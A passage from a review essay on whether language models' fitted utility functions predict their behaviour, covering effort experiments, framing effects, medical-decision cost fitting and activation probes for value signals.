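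The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. The same method measured the effect of other changes to the prompt:

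| Version | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| high-ranked outcome | low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| urged to make an effort | no urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "world-class" writer | "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| harmful outcome | no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The first comparison used 8,400 pairs of entries. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the preferred outcome, and an effect of more than about 4 percentage points is unlikely. By comparison, urging the model to try added 27 percentage points.

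The other rows rule out the obvious alternative explanations. The judges could detect better writing, the models could produce it, and what the sponsor promised to fund could affect quality, since harmful causes made the writing worse. We also can't save the utility function by assuming that effort has no disutility for the model. A maximiser would then write its best in every condition, but urging improved the writing even when the prize was funding for a children's hospital. If effort does have disutility, a better prize should lead the model to make more effort.

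The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and may have responded to harmful causes only because training had taught them to avoid anything that sounds harmful. They may also have learned to produce work of a certain standard whatever the stakes. Either explanation would account for the result, but would also mean that the fitted utilities do not guide this kind of behaviour. The experiment is strong evidence against one version of the prediction claim, that a model's ranking of outcomes predicts how hard it works for them. It is not evidence against the as-if claim about the forced choices.

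Preferences may matter more when the behaviour resembles the question used to measure them. In Zhou and Ackerman's summary of *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising someone where to donate is more like choosing between two causes than writing a good essay is.

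There is a similar mismatch between models' answers to questionnaires and their choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much weight models give to a partner's payoff and to the environment, using both standard questionnaires of one-off decisions and strategic games. The questionnaires gave higher estimates for both weights. Every model appeared to care a great deal about the environment in the questionnaires and much less in the games. Someone who inferred a model's utility function from the questionnaires would therefore overestimate how generously it plays.

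Wording can also change choices between the same goods. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card the smallest. A treat may reasonably count as a different outcome from a routine purchase, but there is less reason for the payment method to change what the product is worth.

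### What a model does and what it reports

Medical decisions allow a stricter comparison, because the right choice depends on both the probability of disease and how bad each mistake would be. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models how likely each patient was to have a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

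Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of disease is 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing the disease, $0.3\times4=1.2$ for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At a probability of 0.6, diagnosing is best, with an expected penalty of 0.4. The researchers worked in reverse, using the model's stated probabilities to find the penalties that best explained its decisions. They also asked each model what penalties it was using.

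The table gives the share of decisions that each set of costs reproduces:

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

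The models' reports describe their behavior poorly. Observing a model's choices is a better way to predict its decisions than asking about its goals. But the comparison overstates how well the fitted costs predict decisions, because the researchers chose those costs to match the same decisions they were tested on. Some models also deferred almost every time, and any function with a low enough cost of deferring reproduces that.

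Yamin and colleagues also told the models to use particular costs and predicted how much this would improve the decisions, assuming that each model adopted the new costs and kept its beliefs. The predictions correlated with the actual improvements at 0.56. The correlation was 0.91 when they used the costs the models seemed to adopt, but they had estimated those costs from the same decisions, so the moderate correlation of 0.56 is better evidence of how well they can predict the improvements.

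Changing the models' beliefs gave a worse result. The researchers put the true probability of disease into the prompt and predicted the improvement, assuming that the models' utility functions stayed the same. These predictions correlated with the actual improvements at −0.26. The models had become less willing to defer, as if seeing the probability had changed the utility of deferring. If an agent combines a stable utility function with its beliefs, new information should change only the beliefs. Separating the two describes the models' decisions well enough under one prompt, but it failed to predict how those decisions would improve when the prompt changed.

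### Looking for utilities in the activations

All these experiments treat the model as a black box. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from the model's activations on its description. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities. This is evidence that the models track utility, but a network may not use a quantity just because a probe can predict it from the activations. A probe might also do well by recognising an outcome's subject, having learned that disasters rank low and large sums of money rank high.

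*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) addresses both problems. The researchers asked Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to choose which of two tasks to carry out, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a probe on the activations. They tested the probe on separate tasks from an independent set of choices, and compared it with a probe trained on another system's representation of the text to see how much the tasks' subject matter alone could explain. They also checked whether the probe's reading changed when the model's evaluation of a task changed, and whether shifting activations along the probe's direction changed the choices. When the model adopted an evil persona, the reading changed sign. The paper concludes that the direction represents an evaluation.

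This evidence comes closest so far to supporting the internal claim for language models, since it covers tracking and at least some control. The choices are about what the model will do next, so they are closer to its own histories than choices about a kayak are. The change of sign suggests that the quantity depends on the character the model is playing. If so, the model has either one function that depends on the prompt or a different function for each persona, and "the model's utility function" is incomplete unless it specifies the persona.

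A stricter test of control would use the random utility equation. In the kayak example, raising the internal utility of \$10 from 0.4 to 0.7 should reduce the share of choices for the kayak from 84% to 69%, and raising it to 1 should reduce the share to 50%. An edit that only made the model more likely to choose one option need not match the equation's predictions across many pairs.

Other studies have found quantities that are closer to values than to utilities. *The Value Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations that reflects whether the model is on the right track. For example, activations along this axis are higher for correct code than for corrupted code. The researchers trained 50 models to pick a particular word over three or four others. The share of trials in which the axis responded most strongly to the favoured word rose from 21%, close to chance, to 36.2%. Training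 on choices therefore changed the axis's responses, although nothing in the training referred to the axis. But it still responded most strongly to another word in nearly two-thirds of trials, so it can't be the only thing that determines the choice.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar individual units, which it calls "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". The dopamine neurons carry information about the error in the model's prediction for its current state. The value neurons overlap between datasets far more than they would by chance, and they also overlap between two models trained from the same base. This is some evidence for the sharing assumption. But the critic in a game-playing network would pass the same test, and in CoinRun the agent walked straight through a wall where the critic's estimate peaked.

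A signal can also come too late in the computation to be a utility. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) extracts an axis from the activations at the last token of a question, just before the model answers whether it supports something. The axis is similar whether the model answers yes or no or gives a rating, so it doesn't just encode the next word. But activations at that point hold the model's final decision, much as some cells in the monkey's orbitofrontal cortex respond to the juice it has chosen. Steering along the axis could therefore change the verdict without changing the evaluation behind it. An experimenter could check by editing the activations earlier, while the model is processing the description of one option, and then asking it to compare that option with several others.
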